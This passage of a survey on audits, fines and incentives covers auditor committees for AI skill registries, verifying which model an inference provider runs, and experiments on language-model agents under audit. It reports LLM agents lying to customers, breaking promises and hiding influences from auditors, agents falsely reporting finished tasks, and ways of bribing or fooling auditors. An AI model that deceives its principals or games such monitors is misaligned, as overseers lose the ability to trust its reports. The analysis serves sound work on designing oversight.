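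Like the storage simulation, this one measured only the overhead of checking, so only the proof supports the claim that agents will behave honestly. The proof assumes that costs and links never change, and Shneidman says the protocol could not run on a live network for this reason. The proof also treats the game as a single round. Michael Afergan showed in 2003 that the original routing scheme is no longer strategyproof when networks play it repeatedly, and Shneidman accepts that this criticism also applies to his version.

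### Counting calls between AI agents

In *Internet 3.0*, Krishanamachari and Rajesh (2025) propose comparing the accounts of AI agents that hire one another. The operator of their proposed marketplace ranks agents by how often other agents call them and how well they perform. Only the two parties to a call know that it took place, so the operator has to rely on their reports.

At regular intervals, each caller signs a report on every agent it has called (the callee). The report gives the number of calls, the number that succeeded, and totals for quality, delay, cost and risk. The callee may publish its own count of the calls it received. If the two counts differ by more than a set tolerance, the operator investigates. Each period, the operator also audits a random sample of about 1% to 5% of the links between callers and callees. It may ask for hashed identifiers of individual calls or for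 proof from secure hardware. Agents that fail an audit lose influence or visibility in the ranking, and the operator may suspend them.

The operator must adjust the counts before comparing them. Callers report running totals in which older calls count for less, but callees report only the calls in the latest period. If a caller makes 100 calls a day and the weight of past calls halves daily, its running total settles at about 200, while the callee reports 100. The operator can recover the day's figure by subtracting half of the previous day's total.

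Comparing the two agents' records is a weaker check here than in the storage network, where an entry that helps one agent uses up another's allowance, so the two have opposite interests. Here, a higher number of calls improves the callee's rank without harming the caller, so the caller could exaggerate the number as a favour. The callee's count is also optional, and without it the operator has nothing to compare with the caller's count.

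Krishanamachari and Rajesh argue that even rare audits make systematic cheating unattractive if penalties follow. If audits always expose a lie, the deterrence formula requires a penalty of at least 100 times the gain from lying at an audit rate of 1%, and 20 times the gain at 5%. Their simulations test the ranking formula, including its resistance to groups of agents that call each other to seem popular, but not the audits.

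Matching counts also don't show how well the callee did its work. Suppose 95 of a caller's 100 calls succeed, but the caller reports only 60 successes. The callee's count and the hashed identifiers confirm only that the 100 calls took place. If the operator has no other evidence, it will almost never detect this lie, and no penalty is large enough to deter it.

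## Giving auditors a reason to audit honestly

A fine deters lying only if somebody carries out the audits. Suppose the bank pays an independent auditor only a bounty of 20 for each false report it exposes, and each audit costs the auditor 1. If all the agents are honest, the auditor loses 1 on every audit and soon stops auditing. Lying then becomes profitable, and once enough agents lie, auditing becomes profitable too.

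Game theorists call this an inspection game. The table shows the average payoffs from one report, using the earlier example in which a lie gains 10, the detection rate is 0.9 and the fine is 222.

| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent lies | Agent −190, auditor 17 | Agent 10, auditor 0 |
| Agent tells the truth | Agent 0, auditor −1 | Agent 0, auditor 0 |

In every cell, either the agent or the auditor would do better by switching. The only equilibrium is therefore a mixed one, in which both act at random and neither can gain by changing the odds. Let x be the share of reports that are false, c the cost of an audit, b the bounty and d the detection rate. The auditor is willing to check some reports and skip others only if checking just breaks even:

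xdb = c, so x = c/(db) = 1/(0.9 × 20) ≈ 5.6%

The agents, in turn, are willing to lie only some of the time if the auditor checks 5% of reports, because at that rate the risk of a fine of 222 just cancels the gain from lying. About 56 of every 1,000 reports are then false. The auditor checks 50 of the 1,000, including about three false ones, and exposes two or three.

A larger fine would not reduce lying. If the bank doubled the fine, the auditor would check half as many reports, and agents would still lie 5.6% of the time, because the auditor has no incentive to check if they lie less often than that. Raising the bounty to 200 would cut the rate to about 0.6%, but no bounty can bring it to zero.

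### Promising to audit

The bank can escape this cycle if it promises to audit a fixed share of reports and keeps the promise even when it expects to find nothing. Jaag (2026), in *Optimal Regulation and Information Institutions with Hidden Network Equilibria*, works out the audit rate for a regulator that wants to direct a public service to the right one of two groups of firms. The regulator asks one group's spokesperson which group that is, but the spokesperson wants the service for their own group either way.

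A successful lie gains the spokesperson G. An audit always reveals the truth, which removes the gain, and the spokesperson then pays a fine F. If the regulator audits with probability ρ, the expected result of lying is (1 − ρ)G − ρF. Jaag requires lying to be worse than honesty by at least a margin δ, which gives

ρ ≥ (G + δ)/(F + G)

With G = 10, F = 222 and δ = 1, the regulator has to audit 4.7% of reports. The margin δ protects it if it slightly underestimates G. For example, if the true gain is 10.5, lying still loses money at this audit rate.

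The regulator must commit to this rate in advance. As Jaag points out, a regulator that expects truthful reports has no reason to pay for an audit once the reports are in. A public random draw could help, because anyone could see which reports it selected and whether an audit followed.

The required rate also rises with the gain from lying. In Jaag's model, the regulator can reduce that gain by taxing the differences between the two groups. When the regulator relies on audited reports, it generally sets a higher tax than it would if it got the same information from a fixed-price certificate.

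The bank's promises do not bind the auditors it hires. The bank can pay them a wage for each audit, so that their pay no longer depends on finding lies, but this also rewards auditors who only pretend to check. At a wage of 1.5, an auditor nets 0.5 if it does the work and 1.5 if it writes "no fault found" without looking. When the agents are honest, that invented finding is also correct. Asking the auditor to repeat a computation and submit the result doesn't help if it can copy the result from the report.

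### Planted errors

To tell a working auditor from an idle one, the bank can plant errors in a share q of the reports it sends out for audit and pay a bonus of 20 for each one found. A careful auditor then expects to earn 18q more than an idle one, which covers the cost of 1 if q is at least 5.6%. This is the same share as in the inspection game, but the false reports now come from the bank and do no damage. The bank can also fine an auditor 20 for each planted error it misses, which halves the required share to 2.8%.

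The bank needs planted errors only among the reports it audits. If it audits 50 reports in 1,000, three planted errors are enough.

David Rahman studied this remedy in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). In his contract, an employer occasionally tells a worker in secret to shirk, and pays the monitor when its report matches the instruction. A monitor that never checks on the worker cannot know when to report shirking.

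Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner designed Truebit to check large computations for a blockchain. It gives auditors errors to find, called "forced errors". The agent that does a computation prepares a correct and an incorrect answer, and a random draw decides which one it must publish. The agent pays no fine for a forced error, and an auditor that challenges one wins a jackpot J. If k auditors challenge the same error, each receives J/2ᵏ⁻¹. An auditor that enters under two names therefore wins the same total as under one, and with three names it wins only three quarters as much.

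Planted errors have to resemble real lies. If they are always large arithmetic mistakes, auditors will look only for large arithmetic mistakes. In both Rahman's contract and Truebit, the agent that makes the error knows about it and could tip off the auditor in return for part of the bonus. The auditor would then find the planted errors and ignore the rest. The bank can avoid this by writing the false reports itself, but only if it can make them look as though they came from an agent.

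### When the liar collects the bounty

Paying a bounty out of a fine can make the fine a weaker deterrent. Suppose whoever submits proof of a lie receives half of a fine of 222. When an audit is about to expose a lie, the guilty agent can have a friend submit the proof first, or submit it under a second name. It then pays 222 and gets 111 back. With an audit rate of 5%, its expected loss per lie falls from 10 to 5, so it comes out 5 ahead per lie on average.

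If the accuser receives a share s of the fine, the deterrence condition becomes

(1 − s)F ≥ g/(pd)

where g is the gain from the lie and p the audit probability. The bank can double the fine to 444, pay out half and burn the rest, meaning that it destroys the money or puts it where neither the agent nor its friends can benefit. The burnt 222 is then what deters the agent. If a stake caps the fine at 222, the bank must audit more often instead:

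| Accuser's share | Bounty | Liar's real fine | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 222 | 5% |
| 20% | 44 | 178 | 6.3% |
| 50% | 111 | 111 | 10% |
| 90% | 200 | 22 | 50% |

These figures assume that the friend always submits the proof first. If other accusers sometimes win the race, the agent recovers less.

Burning part of the fine gives the liar and the auditor a reason to agree on a bribe. An auditor with proof of a lie can claim a bounty of 111, but its silence is worth 222 to the liar, so any bribe between these amounts leaves both better off. If the bank paid the whole fine as a bounty, no bribe could benefit both, but a liar whose friend collected the bounty would lose nothing. The bank cannot solve both problems by adjusting the accuser's share. It needs a second auditor that may find the same lie, so that bribing the first does not guarantee silence.

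Bounties can also attract false accusations. An accuser cannot fake proof that consists of two contradictory signed statements. But if an accusation only triggers an audit, and audits wrongly find 2% of truthful reports false, then accusing honest agents at random earns an average of 0.4 when the bounty is 20. Requiring a deposit, which the accuser loses if the audit finds nothing, removes this profit. A deposit of 1 is more than enough, and it also pays for the wasted audit.

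A larger deposit discourages weaker suspicions. Ignoring false alarms, an accusation is worth making if the accuser thinks the report is false with a probability of at least

D/(d(b + D))

where D is the deposit. With a bounty of 20, this is about 5% for a deposit of 1 and 56% for a deposit of 20. A high deposit may therefore silence a neighbour that has good but incomplete evidence. It does little against a liar's friend, who knows that the accusation is true and expects to get the deposit back.

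### Agents that have to punish each other

A system without a bank cannot pay wages or bounties, so its agents need another reason to act against cheats. In the backup service of Aiyer and colleagues, the simplest punishment also saves the punisher effort. An agent waiting for a message from a neighbour ignores that neighbour and sends it nothing until the message arrives. The silent neighbour risks losing access to the service.

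An agent that sends its messages too early or too late must send the others an extra message as a "penance". Receiving this message uses bandwidth, which would give an agent a reason to overlook bad timing, so the protocol exempts the agent that reported it. Aiyer and colleagues also made the message that says "I received nothing in time" at least as long as the message it replaces, so an agent saves no bandwidth by pretending that a proposal never reached it.

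Each agent also keeps a list of neighbours that have failed to respond for a very long time, a week in the prototype. Everyone stops dealing with a neighbour once the agents listing it outnumber the broken or malicious agents the system can tolerate. A group of 30 can tolerate nine, so excluding an agent takes ten accusers, at least one of whom must be neither broken nor malicious.

For storage requests, the group does the reporting itself. An agent submits its request to the group, and every member records it. If the other agent does not answer in time, the group issues a signed statement recording the failure, so no single agent has to decide whether to complain. The drawback is that every member processes every request, and Aiyer and colleagues suggest splitting large systems into groups of 10 to 30.

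They claim that agents have no incentive to withhold a deserved punishment. Shneidman objects that an agent may tolerate mild cheating by a neighbour that stores its data. This objection applies when punishing the neighbour would cost the agent more than the cheating does. If moving the data elsewhere would cost the agent 5 and the cheating costs it 2, the agent will keep quiet unless somebody offers it a reward of more than 3.

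The disagreement is about what a rational agent values. Aiyer and colleagues assume that the service is worth far more to each agent than it costs, and that no agent will accept any increase in the risk of failure. Such an agent would move its data as soon as it doubted the neighbour. Shneidman's agent weighs a small risk against a guaranteed expense, which seems more realistic for someone backing up holiday photographs.

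PeerReview has the same weakness, since its checkers receive nothing for replaying other agents' logs. In 2014, Amadou Diarra, Sonia Ben Mokhtar and colleagues proposed *FullReview*, a version with built-in incentives for networks in which checkers may be selfish. They proved that following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium, so an agent gains nothing by skipping its part of the work as long as it expects the others to do their checks. In their tests on video streaming and anonymous routing, FullReview added only a small overhead compared with PeerReview.

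### Paying auditors to agree with the majority

When no bank can confirm whether an audit was correct, a system can ask several auditors and reward those who agree with the majority. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng et al., 2026) uses this rule in SIGIL, a registry for "skills", which are packages of instructions and tools that an AI agent can load. Some skills contain hidden malicious instructions.

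At least five auditors examine each skill and vote on whether it is safe. Their votes count in proportion to their reputation, which starts at 100 and can rise to 1,000. The registry accepts the skill if at least 60% of the weighted vote is "safe". An auditor that voted with the result receives up to the base reward, in proportion to its reputation, and one that voted against it pays a fine of twice the base reward.

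An auditor with full reputation breaks even if it agrees with the result two thirds of the time. A newcomer earns only a tenth of the base reward per vote but pays the full fine, so it has to agree about 95% of the time to break even.

Shen and colleagues simulated 600 rounds with 15 honest and 5 malicious auditors, choosing five of the 20 for each round. Each auditor began with 100 credits, earning 0.56 for a correct vote and losing 1.12 for an incorrect one, so newcomers received the full reward from the start.

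| Type of auditor | Credits after 600 rounds |
|---|---|
| Always votes correctly | 189 |
| Votes correctly 80% of the time | 148 |
| Malicious, votes incorrectly half the time | 35 |
| Malicious, votes correctly 30% of the time | 0 |

They also tried other fines. With a fine of 1.5 times the base reward, auditors that were right only 65% of the time could still make a profit. With a fine of four times the reward, auditors that were right 80% of the time lost about 65 credits over 600 rounds, a loss that might drive useful auditors away.

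Shen and colleagues conclude that honest auditing is the only equilibrium. But in their proof they consider a single auditor and assume that the other 19 vote truthfully. If the other 19 approve everything, the remaining auditor also earns the most by approving everything, at least until somebody proves that a skill was malicious. Jaag describes the same problem with two spokespeople who receive a payment when their reports agree. A large enough payment makes honesty an equilibrium, but always giving the same answer, whatever the truth, can also be an equilibrium.

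The paradox of the idle auditor also arises here. Suppose 10% of skills are malicious and the other auditors always vote correctly. An auditor at full reputation earns an average of 0.39 credits per vote by voting "safe" without looking, and 0.56 by auditing perfectly. Careful work is therefore worthwhile only if it costs less than 0.17 credits per vote. If only 1% of skills are malicious, that limit falls to less than 0.02.

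### When the majority is wrong

Even a good committee makes mistakes, and when it does, this payment rule fines the auditors that were right. Shen and colleagues gave six scanning tools one vote each on 1,079 skills and accepted a skill if at least four tools called it safe. The verdicts were 97.6% accurate, but the committee rejected 4.5% of the harmless skills and accepted 1.5% of the malicious ones. They warn that scanners had helped to select and label the skills, so the test was not fully independent of the tools.

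SIGIL can correct a wrongful approval later. If a challenger brings evidence that an approved skill is malicious and a second audit confirms it, each auditor that approved the skill pays a fine of twice the base reward. The challenger receives 30% of the total, the auditors that voted "unsafe" share 40%, and the system's treasury keeps 30%. If the challenge fails, the challenger pays for the second audit. Because the challenger's share comes from every approving auditor's fine, one of those auditors can profit by having a friend bring the evidence. If four auditors approved the skill, their fines total 8 base rewards. The guilty auditor pays 2 and its friend collects 2.4, so the only penalty left is the loss of reputation.

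Auditors that dissent may still lose money. Suppose four auditors of equal reputation approve a malicious skill and one votes against it. The dissenter first pays a fine of 2 base rewards. If a second audit reverses the decision, the four approving auditors pay fines totaling 8, and the dissenter receives 40% of that, or 3.2, for a net gain of 1.2. If three approve and two dissent, each dissenter receives only 1.2, for a net loss of 0.8. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this shortfall and say that a gain in reputation partly makes up for it.

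Even the lone dissenter takes a risk. If it had voted with the others, it would have earned a base reward at once and paid a fine of 2 only if the decision was later reversed. At full reputation, and ignoring changes in reputation, dissent is worthwhile only if the chance of a reversal is above 58%.

### When somebody buys the majority

Shen and colleagues assume that a rational developer would never offer an auditor a bribe larger than the fine. But a developer whose skill steals passwords may gain far more than 1.12 credits from having the skill approved, and may not have to pay large bribes.

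Vitalik Buterin described a cheaper way to bribe voters in 2015. In SIGIL, the developer would promise each of five auditors slightly more than 1.68 credits, payable only if they vote "safe" and lose the vote. This covers the fine of 1.12 and the lost reward of 0.56. An auditor that accepts earns slightly more than an honest one if "safe" loses, and much more if "safe" wins. All five therefore vote "safe", and because "safe" wins, the registry approves the skill and the developer owes them nothing.

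If the auditors have equal reputations, at most two can vote "safe" and still lose, so the developer risks little more than 3.4 credits. The fee for submitting the skill is 2.8. But the auditors risk a later fine and a loss of reputation if the skill turns out to be malicious, so the developer may have to pay them to take that risk.

Shen and colleagues tested collusion only with malicious auditors in the minority. The low starting reputation helped in these tests. When 40% of auditors were malicious, the committee accepted 0.8% of malicious skills if newcomers started with a tenth of the maximum reputation, and 7.9% if they started with four tenths. The tests show that a minority of new identities has little influence, but not what happens when established auditors accept bribes.

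### Panels that reject sound work

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar payment rule to the reasoning of AI models. It divides a chain of reasoning into segments and sends each one to programs, language models or human experts to audit. Each auditor first publishes a hash of its vote combined with a random number and reveals the vote later, so auditors cannot copy each other.

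A human auditor receives 6 for agreeing with the consensus. An auditor who disagrees is fined 8 with a probability of at most one half. Huang and colleagues assume that an honest expert makes a mistake 30% of the time, and calculate that the expert still earns an average of at least 3 per segment. A malicious auditor who always votes incorrectly loses an average of 4 per segment when the probability of a fine is highest. With 1,440 segments a day, the researchers put the chance that an honest auditor fails to make a profit at less than one in 10⁸⁰.

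These figures assume that the consensus is correct. In Huang and colleagues' example, a panel has five human auditors, a tenth of human auditors are malicious, and a segment passes only if at least four of the five approve it. Each auditor then votes correctly with a probability of 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Huang and colleagues state that about 85% of segments receive at least four correct votes, but their formula gives only 39%, so the panel would reject most sound segments.

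This reverses the incentive. If all five auditors have equal stakes and the other four behave as Huang and colleagues assume, an auditor that knows a segment is sound will agree with the panel 53% of the time if it votes "pass" and 84% of the time if it votes "fail". Even at the highest risk of a fine, it earns an average of 1.3 for voting truthfully and 4.4 for lying.

A larger panel that decides by simple majority would make fewer mistakes. Huang and colleagues calculate that, if no auditors are malicious, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 57% with 7 auditors and at most 19% with 21. But this assumes that the auditors err independently. If all 21 rely on the same language model, they may repeat the same error, and the payment rule will reward all of them for it. Huang and colleagues therefore recommend auditors that use different families of models.

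They propose mixing items with known answers into the tasks on a separate marketplace, where people label training data for AI models. The same test would suit their audit panels, because an auditor that correctly passed a segment known to be sound could then earn its reward even if the other four rejected it.

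## Auditing AI services by running the work again

A panel has to vote on whether a step of reasoning is sound because no program can settle it. It is easier to check which model wrote a reply, since an auditor can run the claimed model on the same input and compare the results, much as neighbours check each other's routing tables. But AI models, unlike routing calculations, often give a different result the second time.

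### Cheaper models and padded bills

Most customers use a large language model through a provider's servers and don't see which model writes the replies, so the provider can charge for one model and run another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that sells access to Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, but answers with the 70-billion-parameter version. A provider can also run a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and needs less memory. A researcher who relies on the advertised model may then publish findings about the wrong one.

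A dishonest provider is harder to catch if it substitutes a cheaper model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a provider that makes this substitution on each request with a small probability. If that probability is 5%, a customer who examines 20 replies has a 36% chance of seeing none from the cheaper model.

Providers can also overcharge their customers. They usually charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes as a unit. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. "Newspaper" might be one token, or it might be "news" and "paper". The customer sees the same word either way, so the provider can report two tokens when the model wrote one. At 10 dollars per million tokens, a reply of 4,000 characters that the model wrote in 1,000 tokens costs 1 cent. If the provider reports 1,100 tokens,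 it costs 1.1 cents.

Publishing the probabilities from which the model picks its tokens would expose an implausible division of the reply into tokens. The provider would then have no fast way to always find the longest plausible division, but a simple shortcut would still often find profitable ones. Charging per character works better. If every character costs the same, it is the only pricing rule that gives the provider no reason to misreport. At 2.50 dollars per million characters, the reply costs 1 cent however the provider divides it, and the provider can keep its average profit margin. The customer can check the bill by counting characters, except for charges for hidden reasoning, which the customer doesn't receive.

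A provider paid per character can still gain by running a cheaper model, which can write replies of the same length. Removing that gain requires somebody to check the work.

### Why a second run can differ

A language model calculates a score for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Each score is the sum of many products, and the computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds this up to 101.

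The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI models divide each sum among thousands of parallel threads. The order of addition, which can slightly change the result through rounding, can depend on the type of processor, the software version and how many other requests the machine is handling. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then change too. Many services also pick tokens partly at random, so an auditor needs the random seed, as in PeerReview.

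### How EigenAI checks a reply

Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, describe a commercial system that removes these differences, so that two honest runs produce exactly the same bytes. The provider, or "operator", and the verifiers who check it must use the same type of GPU and the same software, which always adds numbers in the same order. The stake behind the system comes from EigenLayer, where people who have already staked money to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge it again to support other services. A reply goes through the following steps:

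1. **Request.** The customer signs a request that fixes the software package, the type of GPU, the rule for picking tokens and the random seed.
2. **Receipt.** The operator runs the model and signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output. It publishes the receipt together with an encrypted copy of both texts.
3. **Waiting period.** The result stays provisional for a fixed time, during which anyone can challenge it.
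4. **Light audit.** A customer or watchdog can ask a few randomly chosen verifiers to repeat the run. A mismatch carries no fine, but it gives grounds for a full challenge.
5. **Full challenge.** A larger committee, chosen in proportion to stake, repeats the run. Each member uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that can prove which program it is running. The decryption key goes only to sealed areas that run the approved program, so the members can check a private text without reading it.
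6. **Vote.** Each member compares its output with the operator's, byte by byte. If at least two thirds find a match, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses its stake, and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.
7. **Division of the stake.** The challenger and the verifiers each receive a share. The system may burn the rest or pay it into a treasury.

Alves and colleagues calculate that cheating loses money if

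(1 − π)G < πS

where π is the probability of a full challenge, G the gain from cheating and S the stake. With a gain of 10 and a stake of 222, π has to exceed 4.3%. This assumes that an exposed operator also loses the gain. A diagram in the same paper uses the stricter condition π > G/S, or 4.5%, which is the right one if the operator keeps the gain. The paper gives no actual audit rates or stakes and leaves them to a vote of the system's governing body.

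Light audits add deterrence only if someone follows up a mismatch with a full challenge. Verifiers may earn small bounties from usage fees for these audits, but this doesn't solve the problem of idle auditors.

A single honest verifier can detect fraud, but punishing it takes a committee. Because a result needs two thirds of the votes to stand, slightly more than a third of the committee can have an honest operator punished for a correct reply. The verifiers also share in the stake they take away, so a dishonest group could profit from doing this. Alves and colleagues assume that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' stake. As a last resort, stakeholders could abandon the corrupted record and continue from a corrected one.

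In the company's own tests, two machines with Nvidia H100 GPUs processed 1,000 prompts, and all 10,000 runs matched exactly. The runs still matched when the researchers varied the number of requests processed together by 20% or ran other programs at the same time. Replies took only about 1.8% longer. But no run on an H100 matched one on the older A100, although the scores differed by about one part in ten million. Faulty memory had also caused mismatches until the researchers turned on error correction.

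Verifiers need a copy of the model, so outsiders cannot use this method on a model its owner keeps secret. The method also does not yet cover agents that call outside services, because a web search may return something different the next day. Alves and colleagues plan to add signed records of these calls.

### When the auditor has to allow for differences

If the auditor cannot reproduce the provider's exact set-up, it has to accept replies that are similar to its own but not identical. If it allows large differences, a provider can pass the audit with a substitute model, but too strict a limit makes honest providers fail.

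*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measures both errors for an audit that sees only the replies. The audit flagged 78% of cases in which the provider had substituted another model. It also flagged 8% of cases in which the provider ran the right model with a slightly different temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. Suppose substitution gains a provider 10 over the period that one audit covers. At the smallest fine that deters it, an honest provider with the unusual temperature would expect to lose

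0.08 × 10/(0.78 − 0.08) ≈ 1.14

in each period. That is five times the loss of 0.23 in the earlier example of false alarms.

Honest providers can differ by more than this. The same study compared pairs of providers that offered nominally the same model at different numerical precision. With eight queries, the test distinguished the two providers of one Qwen model perfectly and did better than chance for a Llama and a DeepSeek model.

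*API-TAIL* therefore treats a range of set-ups as honest, instead of comparing the provider with a single reference copy. It requires a false-alarm rate of at most 10% for every honest provider tested, in at least 16 of 20 repeated calibrations. A 10% rate may be good enough for a warning, but it is too high for an automatic fine. If an honest provider were tested every month and the errors were independent, it could have a 72% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

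But the errors may not be independent. An honest provider's unusual setting stays in place between audits, so a second audit may repeat the first one's mistake. In that case, fining only after two failed audits would not protect the provider.

### A stake that shrinks

Even if audits never err, a fine that deters one false reply may not deter a provider that answers thousands. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, study systems that take only a fraction α of the stake for each exposed lie. Let g be the saving from running the cheaper model, p the audit probability and S₀ the initial stake. The usual one-round condition is the basic deterrence formula with a fine of αS₀:

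pαS₀ ≥ g

With g = 10, p = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the stake has to be 5,000, which makes the first fine 1,000.

The provider receives payment with the reply, before any audit, so an exposed lie costs it part of its stake but not the payment. It can then keep serving customers with a smaller stake. Each lie still saves it 10, but the expected fine falls with the stake, to 8 after one exposed lie (when the stake is 4,000) and 6.4 after two (when it is 3,200).

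A provider that always cheats expects its stake to be S₀(1 − pα)ᵗ after t rounds. Let δ be the discount factor, which says how much a payment in the next round is worth today. It is below 1 mainly because the provider may leave the system. Added up over all rounds, the savings and the expected fines are worth

savings: g/(1 − δ)

fines: pαS₀/(1 − δ + δpα)

For the fines to be at least as large as the savings, the corrected condition is

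pαS₀ ≥ g(1 + δpα/(1 − δ))

Dividing both sides by pα shows where the difference comes from:

S₀ ≥ g/(pα) + δg/(1 − δ)

The first term is the old requirement, and the second is the present value of what the provider could save by cheating in future rounds. With δ = 0.95, the second term is 190, so the stake has to be 5,190, which is 3.8% more than the old requirement. With δ = 0.995, it has to be 6,990.

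These figures understate the effect of the number of queries. Shang and colleagues define a round as one day but give the saving for a single query. A provider that answers 1,000 queries a day saves 10,000 a day by cheating, which raises the second term from 190 to 190,000.

Their estimate for existing systems is less convincing than their algebra. They calculate that an EigenAI operator who always cheated would increase its profit by 5.4% to 8.2%. This assumes an audit rate of 1% and a loss of 20% of the stake, but neither of those two figures appears in the EigenAI paper. The estimate also assumes a stake that only just meets the one-round condition, whereas stakes in their own data are 1,000 to 10,000 times the payment for a query. If cheating saves a quarter of the payment, the corrected condition requires a stake of only about 130 times the payment, assuming, as they do, one query per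 round.

Taking a provider's whole stake the first time it is caught lying solves the problem, because the provider also loses its future income. In simulations with this rule, cheating providers ended up more than 80% worse off than honest ones. A system could also make providers restore their stake before serving anyone else, which would keep the fine at 1,000.

Shang and colleagues propose a more elaborate remedy. The system audits a provider more often if its replies or response times look suspicious, takes a larger share of the stake from providers with a bad record, and keeps the stake locked for a period after a provider asks to leave. In a simulation with deliberately weak initial penalties, cheating at the most profitable constant rate still earned a provider 6.2% more than honesty, compared with 13.6% under a system with fixed audits. In further runs, raising the basic penalty from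 10% to 30% of the stake removed this gain. Their proof covers only providers that cheat at a constant rate.

The proofs also assume that audits are always correct. Shang and colleagues mention noisy audits mainly to explain why real systems avoid taking the whole stake, but taking a fraction does not protect honest providers for long. If a provider answers 1,000 queries a day, the system audits 1% of them, and 2% of the audits raise false alarms, the provider would lose a fifth of its remaining stake about every five days. After 50 days, it would typically have about a tenth left. The remedy has a related weakness because it assumes that an honest provider never looks suspicious. Exact repetition, as in EigenAI, would avoid both problems wherever it works.

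### Simple learners under audit

The calculations so far assume that agents know the odds. *AME* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2026) simulates agents that have to learn them. AME is a proposed system for sharing the revenue from AI-generated images among the people who supplied data, models and prompts. Other agents do the computing and can save money by cutting corners.

On average, the computing costs an agent 60% of its payment R, and cheating saves 80% of that cost, or 0.48R. An exposed cheat loses both the payment and the stake S. At an audit rate of 10%, cheating therefore loses money if

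0.1(R + S) > 0.48R

which means a stake of more than 3.8 times the payment.

The simulation had 100 agents and ran for 500 rounds. Each agent kept running estimates of what honesty and cheating each earned. It usually chose the action with the higher estimate but sometimes chose at random.

| Rules | Share of honest choices at the end |
|---|---|
| No audits or fines | 1.2% |
| Stakes and 10% audits | 89.1% |
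| Stakes, 10% audits and reputation | 95.7% |
| Stakes and 100% audits | 98.8% |

AME's own design is the one with a reputation system, which reduces the future income of agents that fail an audit. Shi and colleagues estimate that reputation has the same effect as raising the audit rate from 10% to about 14%. Auditing everything costs ten times as much as auditing 10%.

The highest and lowest figures reflect the agents' random choices. By round 500, an agent still chose at random about 2.4% of the time. If half of those choices were honest, agents that had fully learned to be honest would act honestly 98.8% of the time, and agents that had fully learned to cheat would do so 1.2% of the time. So every agent probably learned to be honest under full audits, while about one in ten preferred to cheat under 10% audits without reputation. The likely reason is that some agents cheated and, by luck,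 escaped audits. An agent that cheats ten times has a 35% chance of never being audited, and its estimates give most weight to recent rounds.

These agents are simple learners with two possible actions. They cannot read the rules, work out the odds or invent a new way to cheat, so the percentages are weak evidence of how language models would behave.

### Language models under audit

The closest test on language models is in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which asked five Qwen and DeepSeek models how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. An auditor can check such a report by replacing one part and seeing whether the answer changes. The penalty for an inaccurate report was a loss of points rather than a fine.

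Suppose changing one fact in a question changes the answer half the time. The auditor tries only three replacements, so its estimate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and even a model that truthfully reports 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 points when the auditor checks that fact. A model that reports 0 loses an average of 0.333. But if the auditor mostly checks the facts the model calls important, and never checks one with a reported influence of 0, the model that reports 0 loses nothing.

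Zhang and colleagues first calculated what a perfectly rational agent would do. When the audit probability rose with the reported importance, the agent hid 36.9% of the influences. When audits did not depend on the report, the agent reported every influence truthfully. Spending 10% of the audit budget on checks that did not depend on the report was enough to make about 98% of the agent's reports truthful.

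The real models then chose from a list of possible reports. When the list showed each report's expected score, they nearly always hid the influences under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When they saw only a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often. Their choices when the scores were shown may therefore reflect little more than an ability to pick the largest number from a list.

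Other experiments include punishments but not audits of false reports. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five language-model agents played a game in which each could keep its money or contribute to a shared pool. In some versions, the agents could announce what they would give, and a manager who saw every contribution could punish individual agents. Qwen gave nothing without messages or a manager. With both, it contributed in 56% to 76% of rounds but broke 13% to 33% of its promises.

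Seyedin and colleagues conclude that enforcement changes what agents do but not whether they lie. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the manager may have changed little. Messages alone had already raised Qwen's contributions to 62% of rounds, with 20% of its promises broken. No rule fined agents for breaking a promise, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o and Grok 3.

Models may not respond much to the risk of discovery either. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), customer-service agents could lie to customers about what the company owed them. Customers detected 72% of the lies when they began with little trust, but only 32% when they began with high trust. The agents' rate of lying differed far less between the two groups, although a rational agent that knew these odds would have lied more to trusting customers.

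*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) varies the audit rate from 5% to 100% but keeps the agents' reports fixed, so it measures only how the payments change. When the system audits one report in 20, it multiplies each audited payment by 20 to keep average payments the same. Payments therefore become erratic at low audit rates. With six agents per query, a 5% rate would also leave about three in four queries without any audit.

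We found no experiment that tested how language-model agents respond to different rates of random audits or different fines for false reports, so it is unclear whether they would follow the deterrence formula.

### Whom a fine moves

When a provider secretly runs a cheaper model, the decision is the company's, not the model's. A fine on the company's stake penalizes the party that chose to lie, so the formulas apply as they would to any other business.

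The case is different when an AI agent falsely reports having finished a task, because the company may not know about the lie or want it, and the agent does not own the stake. The fine can affect the agent's conduct only if the company describes it in the agent's instructions, builds a similar penalty into its training or replaces the model. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that instructions work best when they spell out the consequences of each choice.

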